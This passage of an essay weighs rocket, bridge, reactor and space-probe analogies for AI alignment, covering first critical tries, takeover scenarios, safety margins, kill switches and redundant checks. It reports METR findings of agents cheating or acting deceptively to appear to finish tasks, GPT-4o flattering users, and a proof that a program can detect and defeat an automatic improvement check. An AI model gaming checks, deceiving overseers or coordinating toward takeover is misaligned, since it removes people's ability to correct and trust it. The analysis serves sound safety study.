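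A defender of the rule can say that good behaviour in current AI systems doesn't count, because these systems are still flying in the lower atmosphere. But then their bad behaviour isn't evidence about reaching the Moon either, and Carlsmith complains that some people who worry about alignment count only the bad cases.

### Steering on the way

Alfonso's most natural objection is that pilots can correct their course. Beth replies that ordinary fins may stop working at great height, so a crew already on a good course could make small adjustments but couldn't turn around like an airplane. She is right about fins, which need air to push against. Above the atmosphere, a crew can change course only by using its engines and remaining fuel.

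Correcting a course requires some idea of what the right course is. For most of a successful flight, the rocket is not heading towards where the crew sees the Moon, so a pilot who steered to keep the Moon in the middle of the window would turn a good trajectory into a bad one. The Apollo crews corrected their course with small engine burns that navigators calculated from the predicted path.

Still, some kinds of correction don't need a theory. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather because it measures the real error and the heater reduces it. With unlimited fuel, a pilot could even steer to the Moon by eye. Correction without a theory works when the visible error is in the same direction as the real one and the means of correction stays strong enough.

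For AI, both conditions are in dispute. If bad behaviour in tests is a fair sign of what is wrong with a system, developers can train the fault away. If a system behaves well in tests for reasons that will not hold elsewhere, more training on the tests may only improve its test results, as a pilot might keep the Moon in the window without being on course to reach it. Correction might also become less effective. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent able to change how it learns, or which changes it accepts, could keep performing well in the short term while later feedback has less and less effect on it, much as a rocket's fins lose their effect in thin air.

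*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check of this sort can accept every real improvement to an AI agent and nothing else. It treats the agent as a program and the check as a gate, a procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement. For any such gate, someone can write a replacement that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no better than the old one or rejects a real improvement.

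The proof covers every possible program, with no limit on running time. If the time limit is fixed and the list of candidates is finite, a gate can use a score computable within that limit to find an improvement on that score whenever the list contains one. But Moser and colleagues also constructed a series of updates in which the limited score rises at every step while true performance falls. In the rocket comparison, each course correction would appear to succeed while the rocket moved further off course.

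These are worst cases, and the proof does not show that ordinary training produces them. A gate can also avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything. Developers willing to reject some real improvements can therefore gain considerable safety without solving the general problem.

### Why solve it beforehand?

The dialogue answers this only briefly. Beth says that aiming will probably take longer to work out than the other safety problems, which makes it the most urgent. This is a reason to start early, but readers noticed that it doesn't explain why the work must be finished before the first launch. If conditions in space turn out to be different, people could learn that by sending things there and observing the results. A rocket that misses the Moon does not destroy the Earth, and SpaceX develops its rockets partly by learning from ones that explode.

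Defenders answer that the dialogue was meant to explain what sort of understanding is missing, and that the case for getting AI right the first time rests on other arguments. That is a fair account of its purpose, but it means the rocket comparison doesn't support the claim that developers will have only one chance. That claim requires two further premises, that a bad enough failure would be irreversible and that no earlier, harmless failure would teach developers what they need to know.

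### Breaking down and succeeding at the wrong thing

Most rocket failures are breakdowns, in which a tank leaks or an engine bursts and the vehicle stops doing anything useful. The AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would keep working. It would plan well, acquire what it needs and get around obstacles to pursue a goal that nobody wanted.

This difference undermines any comparison between AI and exploding rockets. An AI project can fail in many ways that leave its makers with a confused or useless system, which couldn't take over anything. A takeover requires a system that works in almost every respect but has the wrong goal. If AI will probably break, that is a reason to expect weak systems, and it may even make a powerful system with the wrong goal less likely.

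Beth, however, describes a rocket that flies exactly as its engineers designed it to and goes past the Moon, not one that explodes. Her comparison is about a machine that works perfectly and ends up in the wrong place, so the objection that a dangerous AI would not break down does not count against her argument.

The analogy stops holding once a rocket misses the Moon, because the rocket drifts and does nothing to stop its makers from building another. A capable AI with the wrong aim might look for new routes to its goal and interfere with attempts to correct it. That would make the AI's failure worse than the rocket's in this respect, but since rockets don't behave this way, they are no evidence that an AI would. Claims about how an AI would respond to correction, or how much damage it would do, need support from studies of AI.

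Some of that evidence now exists, for small-scale cases. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, found in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Some runs that looked successful turned out to involve cheating. Unlike a rocket explosion, competent work towards the wrong end can pass for success until someone examines how the agent did it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. So current systems do sometimes pursue the wrong end skilfully, but the ends METR observed were immediate, such as a finished task or a good score.

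### What became of the mathematics

Beth defends a research programme called agent foundations, which MIRI made its main focus from 2013. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new projects that involved more engineering, while a small team continued agent foundations. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the newer work had "largely failed". MIRI's leaders concluded that little of the progress anyone had made on alignment, including their own, came close to what smarter-than-human AI would require, and in 2023 they turned to policy and public communication.

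MIRI's Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that a network set up for several of the departing researchers had raised relatively little money. The research in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) consists of papers on the technical side of governing AI.

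MIRI's leaders, the people who most wanted a theory of how to aim AI, concluded that advanced AI would probably be built before the theory was ready. They still considered the theory necessary, as calculus is for rockets. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes their growing hope for an agreement between governments to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. This change of strategy is consistent with the third premise.

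Some of the mathematics has lasted. *Logical Induction* (2016), from MIRI, describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. The algorithm treats the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical claims. The prices are good enough, roughly, if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The algorithm learns to predict patterns among mathematical facts, often long before it could check each one. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the method the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. An October survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), still cites the tiling agents paper.

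A project led by Google researchers has also used these ideas. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that regard themselves as part of the world they are predicting. Two such agents face a regress, since each has to predict what the other predicts about it. The paper avoids this regress by using reflective oracles, an earlier construction from MIRI's programme. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and that answer at random where any fixed answer would contradict itself. With these oracles, idealized agents can form consistent predictions of each other, and two identical agents can find reason to cooperate where, under standard game theory, cooperating would be irrational. The paper does not provide a way to choose what the agents pursue.

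An employee who commented on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post considered the team a clear success because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The programme has been much less successful by the standard of the diamond test. A reader of MIRI's strategy update cautioned against concluding that the approach is hopeless. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them had started from similar assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century also started from a shared assumption, which was false, and spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

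## Bridges and stress: known loads, safety margins and written specifications

The Moon comparison is about aim, but Soares compared rockets with airplanes to argue that stress makes small defects more destructive in both rockets and general AI systems. Launch records support the premise about rockets, but stress explains only part of those records.

### How often rockets fail

In 2025 rockets reached orbit in 321 of 329 attempts, according to *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights that year. A launch was therefore about 18,000 times as likely to fail as an airline flight was to have an accident. Many of the airline accidents were tail strikes, damage on the ground and the like, and only eight were fatal.

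New rockets fail much more often than the average rocket. Slingshot Aerospace's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, about a German rocket that fell into the sea on its first flight in March 2025, lists early flights of new rockets since 2010.

| Flights | Number | Failures or accidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flights of new rockets since 2010 (Slingshot Aerospace) | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Second flights (Slingshot Aerospace) | 26 | 7 | 27% |
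| Third flights (Slingshot Aerospace) | 18 | 1 | 6% |
| All orbital launches in 2025 (Jonathan's Space Pages) | 329 | 8 | 2.4% |
| Airline flights in 2025 (IATA) | 38.7 million | 51 | 0.00013% |

Stress can't explain the improvement from first flights to third flights, because a rocket goes through much the same heat, pressure and vibration each time. Some of the improvement comes from companies giving up on bad rockets, which then have no third flight to count. Much of the rest comes from engineers finding and removing defects. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), which predicts the reliability of American military and intelligence launches, found from the history of more than 800 missions that experience with a family of rockets was among the most important influences on success. SpaceX's Falcon 9 family had flown 721 times by the end of November 2026, with three complete or partial failures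 in flight.

The builder's experience matters too. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) found that new rockets from American developers with at least five earlier successful launches failed in 15 of 151 first and second flights, or about 10%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Slingshot Aerospace's 45%, because Cross and Vesely also counted an old rocket with a new engine or upper stage as new.

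Cross and Vesely wrote the paper because standard risk models had been much too optimistic about early flights. Those models describe a mature rocket, after testing and use have exposed many of its design and installation errors. On a first flight the errors are still there, and the chance of failure can be ten times as high.

Soares's argument is about stress, which affects how much damage a defect does, rather than experience, which affects how many defects remain. An AI model isn't under physical stress such as heat or vibration, but the consequences of its errors grow with what it can do. If a chatbot mistakes a file for a duplicate, it gives a user bad advice, but an agent that makes the same mistake with access to the company's servers may delete the only copy.

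More capable systems also tend to make fewer errors, which Soares's comparison leaves out. If a better agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, the total harm doubles if each mistake does twenty times the damage, but halves if each does only five times the damage. We can't tell from the rocket record which case applies to AI.

### A thousand parts that all have to work

Engineers have a simple calculation for machines in which every part is necessary. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, each of which works 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that they all work is

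0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The machine fails in nearly two out of three attempts, even though each part almost never fails. If harsher conditions double each part's failure rate to 0.2%, the machine works only about 14% of the time. For the machine to work 99% of the time, each part must work 99.999% of the time.

Cross and Vesely used this method on an imaginary new rocket with two stages, five liquid-fuelled engines and two solid boosters. Each of its seven groups of components had at most about a 4% chance of failing, but the combined chance of losing the first flight was 13%. The estimate fell to about 1.3% after ten flights without a failure.

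Spare parts can make the machine much more reliable. If it has two copies of every part and needs only one of each pair, a pair fails about once in a million attempts, and all 1,000 pairs work 99.9% of the time. But this assumes that the copies fail independently, and a spare doesn't help if both copies have the same design error. The same problem arises when copies of an AI model check each other's work, because they have the same weights and may make the same mistake.

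A long task is more like a chain of 1,000 necessary parts than a neural network is, since researchers can remove many of a network's connections with little effect. An agent that takes 1,000 steps, gets each one right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake will finish without error about 37% of the time. Agents do check their work and go back, so 37% isn't an estimate of how often they succeed, but it shows how much they depend on correcting errors.

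### How engineers choose a safety margin

Nobody knows exactly how strong a beam is or how heavy its worst load will be, so bridge engineers consider a range of values for both when they set the safety margin.

Suppose a beam's strength averages 30 units with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 3. The heaviest load it will meet averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 4. Assume that the two vary independently and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The beam fails if the load exceeds the strength, so the engineer needs to know how often strength minus load falls below zero. On average the difference is

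30 − 20 = 10,

and its standard deviation is

√(3² + 4²) = 5.

Zero lies two standard deviations below the average, which gives a failure probability of about 2.3%.

If heavier traffic raises the average load to 26, the average difference shrinks to 4, or 0.8 standard deviations, and the failure probability rises to about 21%. A 30% heavier load makes failure nine times as likely, even though the beam is still stronger than the average load.

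Knowing less about the load has a similar effect. If the average load stays at 20 but the standard deviation doubles to 8, the failure probability rises from 2.3% to about 12%.

A 2.3% risk of failure is too high for a public bridge. American bridge standards set a target margin of about 3.5 standard deviations, which in this model means roughly one failure in 4,300. The beam in the example would need an average strength of 37.5 to meet that target, so making it a quarter stronger would cut the risk about a hundredfold.

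Bridges mostly fail under loads other than everyday traffic. Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono studied 503 bridge failures in the United States between 1989 and 2000, when the country had nearly 600,000 bridges. Floods, including erosion around foundations, caused about half of the failures. Overloading and collisions caused another fifth.

AI developers can't yet calculate a model's safety margin as engineers do for a beam, because they have no agreed unit for the "load" that a situation puts on a model's good behaviour, or for the model's strength. They can count how often a model misbehaves in a set of tests, which is like driving a sample of traffic over a bridge and recording whether it stands. An engineer would learn little from this about how much spare strength the bridge has, or whether it would survive a flood.

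### Two bridges outside their builders' experience

In 1900 the engineer Theodore Cooper lengthened the planned main span of a railway bridge near Quebec from 1,600 to 1,800 feet (about 550 metres), which would have made it the longest of its kind in the world. The designers did not properly recalculate the bridge's own weight, and construction was well under way by the time they noticed. The extra weight raised the stresses by roughly 7 to 10%, and Cooper decided that the bridge could bear the increase.

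The bridge was also weaker than its designers thought, because the latticework holding its compressed members together was too light. In August 1907 engineers at the site saw some of these members bending. Cooper sent a telegram ordering that no more load be added, but the order didn't reach the site in time. The southern half collapsed on 29 August and killed 75 workers. In terms of the beam example, the load was higher and the strength lower than the designers had assumed, and together these errors used up the safety margin.

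The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 68 km/h. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of a much stronger wind. But they had followed a fashion for light, slender suspension bridges, and the deck was so narrow and shallow that it began to twist. As it twisted, it drew more energy from the wind, which made it twist further. Making the bridge stronger against a steady push would not necessarily have saved it, because the designers had not accounted for the wind forces that built up as the deck twisted.

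The engineer Henry Petroski saw a pattern in such failures. A successful design encourages engineers to build a longer or lighter version, and each success makes the old margins look wasteful. Eventually an effect too small to matter in the earlier structures becomes large enough to bring down a newer one. Petroski drew on work by Paul Sibly and Alistair Walker, who noticed that major bridge failures since 1847 had come about thirty years apart, roughly the time it takes a new generation of engineers to take over. Five failures are too few to rule out coincidence, but the account of how margins shrink doesn't depend on the thirty-year interval.

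An AI developer whose last five models caused no disaster could make the same mistake. That record is evidence about the conditions those models met, and the developer may not know how close any of them came to failing. But after Tacoma Narrows collapsed, bridge engineers stiffened a similar bridge in New York and began testing designs in wind tunnels. They could learn from the collapse because it left other bridges standing.

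### Reactors: small margins and little time

A nuclear reactor adds the problem of speed. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and power holds steady when each generation of splits causes an equal number in the next. Nearly all the neutrons appear at once, but about 0.65% of those from uranium-235 arrive seconds or minutes later, and operators depend on these delayed neutrons to control the reactor.

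If each generation of neutrons is 0.1% larger than the last, growth still depends on the delayed neutrons, and power takes about a minute to multiply by 2.7. If each generation is 0.75% larger, growth no longer depends on them, and the same increase can take a tenth of a second. A change of less than one percentage point therefore makes power rise too fast for people to manage.

Engineers can design a reactor to resist a runaway chain reaction. In most reactors, overheating slows the reaction, but at Chernobyl in 1986, boiling cooling water sped it up. The comparison would fit AI development if AI systems improved their successors too fast for people to keep up, but we cannot infer from neutron physics whether this will happen or at what point it would begin.

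### Can an open-ended agent have a specification?

Stuart Russell once said that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because not falling down is part of what "bridge" means. He wants AI researchers to think of safety the same way. In *AI*, he objects to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that AI systems arrive like an alien spaceship and someone else then has to make them harmless.

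Russell adds that researchers who did their job right wouldn't have to do any testing. The history of bridges doesn't support a claim that strong. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had calculations showing that it would stand, but a wind tunnel test might have revealed what the calculations left out. Formal proofs about software are also only as good as the specification.

It is at least easy to specify that a bridge must not fall down. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI believes AI developers should write detailed specifications too. In 2021 he said that people worried about extinction from AI had rejected the safety practices of other engineering fields, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. A year later he said the most important thing they could do was "write a damn specification", and imagined hundreds of pages listing the right behaviour and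 the acceptable errors for different applications.

Steven Byrnes spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm before turning to AI safety. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, replies to Achiam by describing how his former colleagues built missile guidance systems and instruments for extreme environments. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.)

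The engineers began by specifying exactly what a device had to do and which temperatures, vibrations and other stresses it would meet. They also had models that predicted the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its parts, including what would happen if a part failed. Then they exposed the device to heat, cold, vacuum and radiation. Besides a pass, they wanted many measurements to compare with the models' predictions, because a mismatch could reveal something the models had missed. Even then, nobody really relied on the device until it had passed a realistic full-scale test, when such a test was possible.

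Byrnes then tries to apply the first step to an AI asked to found a company and run it for decades, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written down what Bezos should do in every situation. Cloud computing, for example, did not yet exist as a business, though it later became a large part of Amazon's. An AI founder would be valuable because it could work out what to do when nobody else knew, so its owner couldn't give it a complete specification in advance.

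Byrnes still considers these practices the minimum for getting anything to work the first time in a very new situation, as his colleagues' instrument for the Parker Solar Probe did. The specification for an AI would presumably describe its motives or disposition instead of its actions, but he says he doesn't know how to write one or test a system against it. He also doubts that any AI company has the time, culture or desire to work this way.

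High reliability would be costly even for a willing company. An engineer who works on large cloud systems commented on the post that once a system is about 99.9% reliable, each further improvement costs far more than the last. The team has to leave out features that are too complicated to check, and every change takes longer.

#### Listing only what is forbidden

Byrnes argues that giving an AI founder only a list of limits, like the law for human founders, instead of instructions for success doesn't solve the problem. He says nobody knows how to ensure, to the standard of his former colleagues, that an AI will obey the law. A capable system pursuing a goal will find loopholes in any list, however long, if it follows only the letter of the rules. If it follows their spirit, he says, a single rule such as "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

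Byrnes is right that a longer document doesn't make a system care about following it, but he underrates how much the added detail can help a system that does care. For example, decent people disagree about whether a medical assistant should tell a worried parent about an adult child's diagnosis. "Don't do bad things" doesn't settle the question, but a detailed rule can. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for current models, covering requests for medical advice or help with biological weapons and questions about whether the model is conscious. These documents describe what developers want a model to do, but developers still need other evidence that it will do so in situations unlike those in which they trained and tested it.

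Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for preventing losses that doesn't require a full description of good behaviour. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the states of the whole system in which those losses could occur. They then look for actions, or failures to act, that could lead to those states, and design controls to prevent them. A reader of Byrnes's post gave the example of a device that lightning could destroy. Its designers can treat "outdoors during a thunderstorm" as a state to avoid without listing everything the device may do indoors.

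Leveson also distinguishes safety from reliability. An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the components can interact in a way nobody planned for. The calculation with 1,000 parts can't account for accidents of this kind.

Her method suits some AI risks well. If a company fears that an agent will destroy its records, the dangerous state is one in which the agent can change the only copy. A backup that the agent has no permission to change protects the records, whatever the agent's goals and however it interprets its instructions. Engineers understand switches much better than neural networks, and the same reader discussion included a proposal to build a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts power to the data centre. The proposal would also limit the system's computing power and electricity.

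These controls answer part of Byrnes's objection about loopholes, because they don't rely on the agent to obey a rule. But the analysts still have to recognize the dangerous states. That is feasible when the danger is losing a database, but much harder when an agent runs a company for years, invents new products and persuades people to give it new permissions. A power switch also helps only if someone sees a reason to use it in time. So people can write a partial specification for an open-ended agent, but how well it protects them depends on how many of the agent's opportunities to do harm they can foresee and control from outside.

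### Are neural networks fragile machines?

Critics of the rocket comparison object that neural networks tolerate changes that would destroy a rocket. Developers can often double a model's size or its training data, change nothing else and get a model that works at least as well, whereas doubling only the size of a rocket's fuel tank would probably make the rocket fail. Researchers can also swap neighbouring layers of a network, the successive stages of its calculations, with little loss of performance. When they disable some components, later ones sometimes compensate. Programmers even find that a model learned well despite several errors in its training code.

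This is good evidence that a network is not like a chain of parts that all have to work. Its tolerance has limits, since training can break down completely if each adjustment to the weights is too large. Still, neural networks are a poor example for the argument that AI will fail because complex machines are delicate.

Defenders of the comparison reply that it was about where the rocket goes. Doubling the thrust in a course correction can leave the rocket undamaged and still make it miss the Moon. A change to training can likewise leave a model's abilities intact while altering what it does with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company attributed this partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model could still write and program,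 so the robustness of its abilities had not prevented the change in its behavior.

The GPT-4o case also gives the critics some support. A fault in training made the model's behaviour worse but didn't give it wholly alien goals, and the company could see the problem and reverse the update. If small errors in training usually cause small errors in a model's goals, developers have more room for mistakes than the comparison with rockets suggests. One case can't establish that, and if the stress argument is right, the same error would do more harm in a more capable system.

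Byrnes objects to relying on this tolerance because a system can be reliable without being robust. A reliable system does a particular thing dependably in particular conditions, while a robust one keeps working when the conditions change. He imagines a car that performs correctly 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 km/h. In cold rain at high speed it might work 10% of the time or not at all, and more indoor laps would not reveal this. He accepts that developers can make language models very reliable at specific tasks, but points out that, despite years of work, nobody had made one that users could not trick into breaking its rules.

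Trial and error works only if the trials resemble the conditions that matter. Byrnes thinks that, even if progress is gradual, any safe test of advanced AI will differ greatly from the decisive conditions, in which large numbers of capable systems act in the world and could seize lasting power. He compares this to checking whether a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere by first testing a bomb a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size. These tests would show only that small bombs are safe, unless someone knew how the danger changed with size. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists addressed that fear by calculating that a fire in the air would lose energy faster than it could produce it. AI developers have no comparable calculation of how a model's behaviour will change as its abilities and opportunities grow.

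## Space probes: systems that may be impossible to repair after launch

Soares expects an AI system smarter than its makers to be like a space probe, which engineers can update only while its radio and update software work. His claim is limited to the parts that make correction possible. Those have to be right at launch, but a probe with a working radio can survive many other mistakes.

### Lost and repaired spacecraft

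The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to weaken. In November 1982, controllers tried to fix the problem by sending software to manage the battery better. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recounts that the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, and controllers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact. The update system had worked for years, but getting it right at launch was not enough, because every later update also had to leave it intact.

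Engineers can fix many problems on a space probe as long as they can still communicate with it. In November 2023 Voyager 1, which NASA had launched in 1977, began sending unreadable data from about 24 billion km away. Radio signals took 22 and a half hours each way. Engineers had one of the probe's computers send back the contents of its memory, and found that a chip holding about 3% of that memory had failed. No single free space in the memory was large enough for the lost code, so in April 2024 they divided it up, stored the pieces in different places and adjusted them to work together. Readable data returned two days later.

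But a working link doesn't help if nobody notices the fault. Mars Climate Orbiter fired small thrusters during its nine-month flight. A program on Earth calculated the push from each firing in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software expected newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every push by that factor. They aimed to pass about 226 km above Mars in September 1999, but the probe came within about 57 km, too deep in the atmosphere to survive.

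The faulty program in the Mars Climate Orbiter mission was on Earth, where someone could have corrected it at any time during the flight. The requirements specified metric units, but NASA (2009) found that neither the programmers nor the testers had used them properly. Several anomalies during the flight hinted at the error, but the team did not understand the spacecraft or communicate well enough to recognize it. The director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, blamed "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error" in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*. Similarly, being able to retrain or withdraw an AI model helps developers only with the faults they notice.

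Ten weeks later NASA lost Mars Polar Lander. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, which reviewed the losses, concluded from tests that the sensors had probably given false landing signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, and that the software later shut off the engines. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* put the shutdown at about 40 metres above the ground and the impact at about 80 km/h. A ground test might have revealed the fault, but engineers had wired the sensors wrongly, and they did not repeat the leg-unfolding part after correcting the wiring. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody could confirm the cause. Even with a perfect radio link, engineers could not have intervened in time, because the descent took about six minutes and a signal took about fourteen to reach Earth.

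A commenter on *Irretrievability* used control theory to explain such losses, saying that a system fails when it goes off course faster than its controllers can observe and correct it. Viking 1's controllers lost all ability to correct it, Mars Climate Orbiter's controllers did not see the error, and Mars Polar Lander's controllers had no time to act. Anyone who claims that an AI system will be beyond repair should say which of these problems its developers would face.

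Space agencies have sent about fifty missions to Mars since 1960, and roughly half failed. Many of the failures were early Soviet missions, some of which never got beyond Earth orbit. All nine missions NASA launched to Mars between 2001 and 2020 worked, and the agency has lost only one of its ten full-size landers. India put a probe into orbit around Mars on its first attempt, in 2014, and China landed a rover on its first attempt, in 2021.

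The record improved partly because a space agency survives the loss of a probe and can learn from the failure. Engineers corrected the fault in Mars Polar Lander's software on a sister craft, which landed safely in 2008 as Phoenix. Yudkowsky accepts in *Irretrievability* that AI differs in this respect, because a lost mission leaves people alive to learn from it, even though its manager may not get another chance.

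### What the first-time successes had

Byrnes's former colleagues could not test their instrument for the Parker Solar Probe inside the Sun's outer atmosphere, yet it worked the first time. However, the probe approached the Sun in stages. Its first close pass, in November 2018, took it to about 24 million km from the Sun, and it first entered the outer atmosphere in April 2021. By December 2024 it had come within about 6 million km. Engineers could compare the measurements from one pass with their predictions before the probe made a closer one.

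Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) cites the Moon landing as a complex task that people got right the first time, and says they generally manage this by learning from similar situations with lower stakes. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 km of the Moon's surface and came back.

The engineers on both missions could also calculate in advance much of what would change in the next step. For example, sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. On its closest pass, the Parker Solar Probe was about 3.6 times nearer to the Sun's centre than on its first, so the sunlight was about 13 times as strong. AI developers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, but not how it will behave.

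Well-tested physics doesn't guarantee that a probe will work. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, propellant vapour leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded as the probe prepared to fire its engine. Yudkowsky points out that NASA knew all the relevant physics and chemistry, had experience from earlier probes, and had tested this one on the ground. Those tests did not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

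A theory can also fail outside the conditions in which people have tested it. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes imaginary scientists who know only Newton's mechanics and have to send a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light. They would miss the target. Their theory has passed an enormous number of tests, and their only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. Newton's theory goes badly wrong only at speeds thousands of times greater than a planet's, and engineers can use it with tiny corrections to guide probes around the solar system. The example is a warning about very large leaps beyond tested conditions, and people disagree about how large a leap AI developers will have to make.

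### Three programs and a vote

Engineers who can't repair a machine can build in spares. Soares says that NASA has three teams write the same software separately, and that the spacecraft then follows the majority. The Space Shuttle instead had four computers that ran the same program and compared results, which protected against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. A fifth computer carried a separately written program as a backup.

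The arithmetic of a three-way vote is attractive. If each program is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

With *p* at 1%, this is about 0.03%, so the vote is wrong about one thirty-fourth as often as a single program.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities worked from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

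But in 1,255 cases two or more versions failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

Suppose each of three programs is still wrong 1% of the time, but a fifth of those errors come from a misunderstanding that all three share. The majority is then wrong about 0.22% of the time, about seven times as often as if their errors were independent. Voting is still more reliable than using a single program, but nearly all the remaining errors come from the shared misunderstanding, and adding more programs with the same misunderstanding would not remove them.

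Copies of one AI model have even more in common than the students' programs did. Developers usually add some randomness to a model's word choices, so the copies' answers can differ, and a vote can catch slips that occur in only some runs, but not a false belief or bad habit that training put into every copy. Models from different companies are better checks, but they aren't independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

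An engineer of large computer systems who read Byrnes's essay hoped that redundancy would make alignment easier. If 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre behave well, they might contain the rest, much as institutions cope with a few unreliable people. This works if the bad 0.1% is scattered at random, but not if all the systems behave well 99.9% of the time and then misbehave together in the same unusual situation. Ordinary programs misbehave together only by accident, but copies of a model with the same unwanted goal could all recognize the same opportunity to pursue it.

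### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a 2022 essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a failure could be irreversible. He grants that developers can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems beforehand. He thinks that with unlimited attempts, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

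A critical try can carry almost no risk, because "critical" describes how bad a failure would be rather than how likely it is. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. If the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker would not survive to learn from the mistake, but bottled water is almost never poisoned.

Whether an attempt counts as a first is a matter of degree. A commenter on *Irretrievability* contrasted the first rocket to reach orbit with a space capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely. The capsule's next flight is critical for its crew, but it is hardly a first. Anyone who argues that a critical try is likely to go wrong has to show that it differs from everything before it in ways that affect the outcome.

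Carlsmith ties a critical try to the point at which AI could disempower humanity if it tried, which need not be a launch, and describes four ways to reach that point. A single system might be able to disempower humanity alone, or several might be able to do it by coordinating. Many systems might also do it without coordinating if they all sought power, either within a short period or over a longer one. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system is ever in this position, and considers that goal plausible. Coordination is harder to rule out, because people may come to rely on some AI systems to restrain others.

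NASA knows when it is launching a probe, but AI developers may not know when a critical try has begun. They may also face several critical tries. If two independent tries each have a one-in-three chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in both is (2/3)², or about 44%.

The 2025 book argues that every safe test of an AI happens before it could overpower its makers, but the result that matters comes after. The supplement compares this to testing whether a co-worker named Bob would make a trustworthy dictator. People could make him mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do in command of an army.

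Developers could try to convince a weaker AI that it has a real chance to take over, and train it not to take that chance. The supplement argues that they would be training a system gullible enough to believe them, and that a system with a real opportunity might behave differently. Developers could also study a model's inner workings, but they would depend on an untested theory of how those workings change as the model becomes more capable.

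Kraus objects that the book does not explain why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough that a mistake could not be undone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls the idea of such a break "anti empirical", because people who defend it could dismiss any success in alignment as evidence from before the break.

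The book is right that slow progress doesn't remove the dividing line. If AI ever becomes able to take over, some test will have been the last safe one, however gradually its abilities grew. But that doesn't mean a system's behaviour changes much when it crosses the line. Small steps might keep the change small, which is the main hope behind releasing AI gradually.

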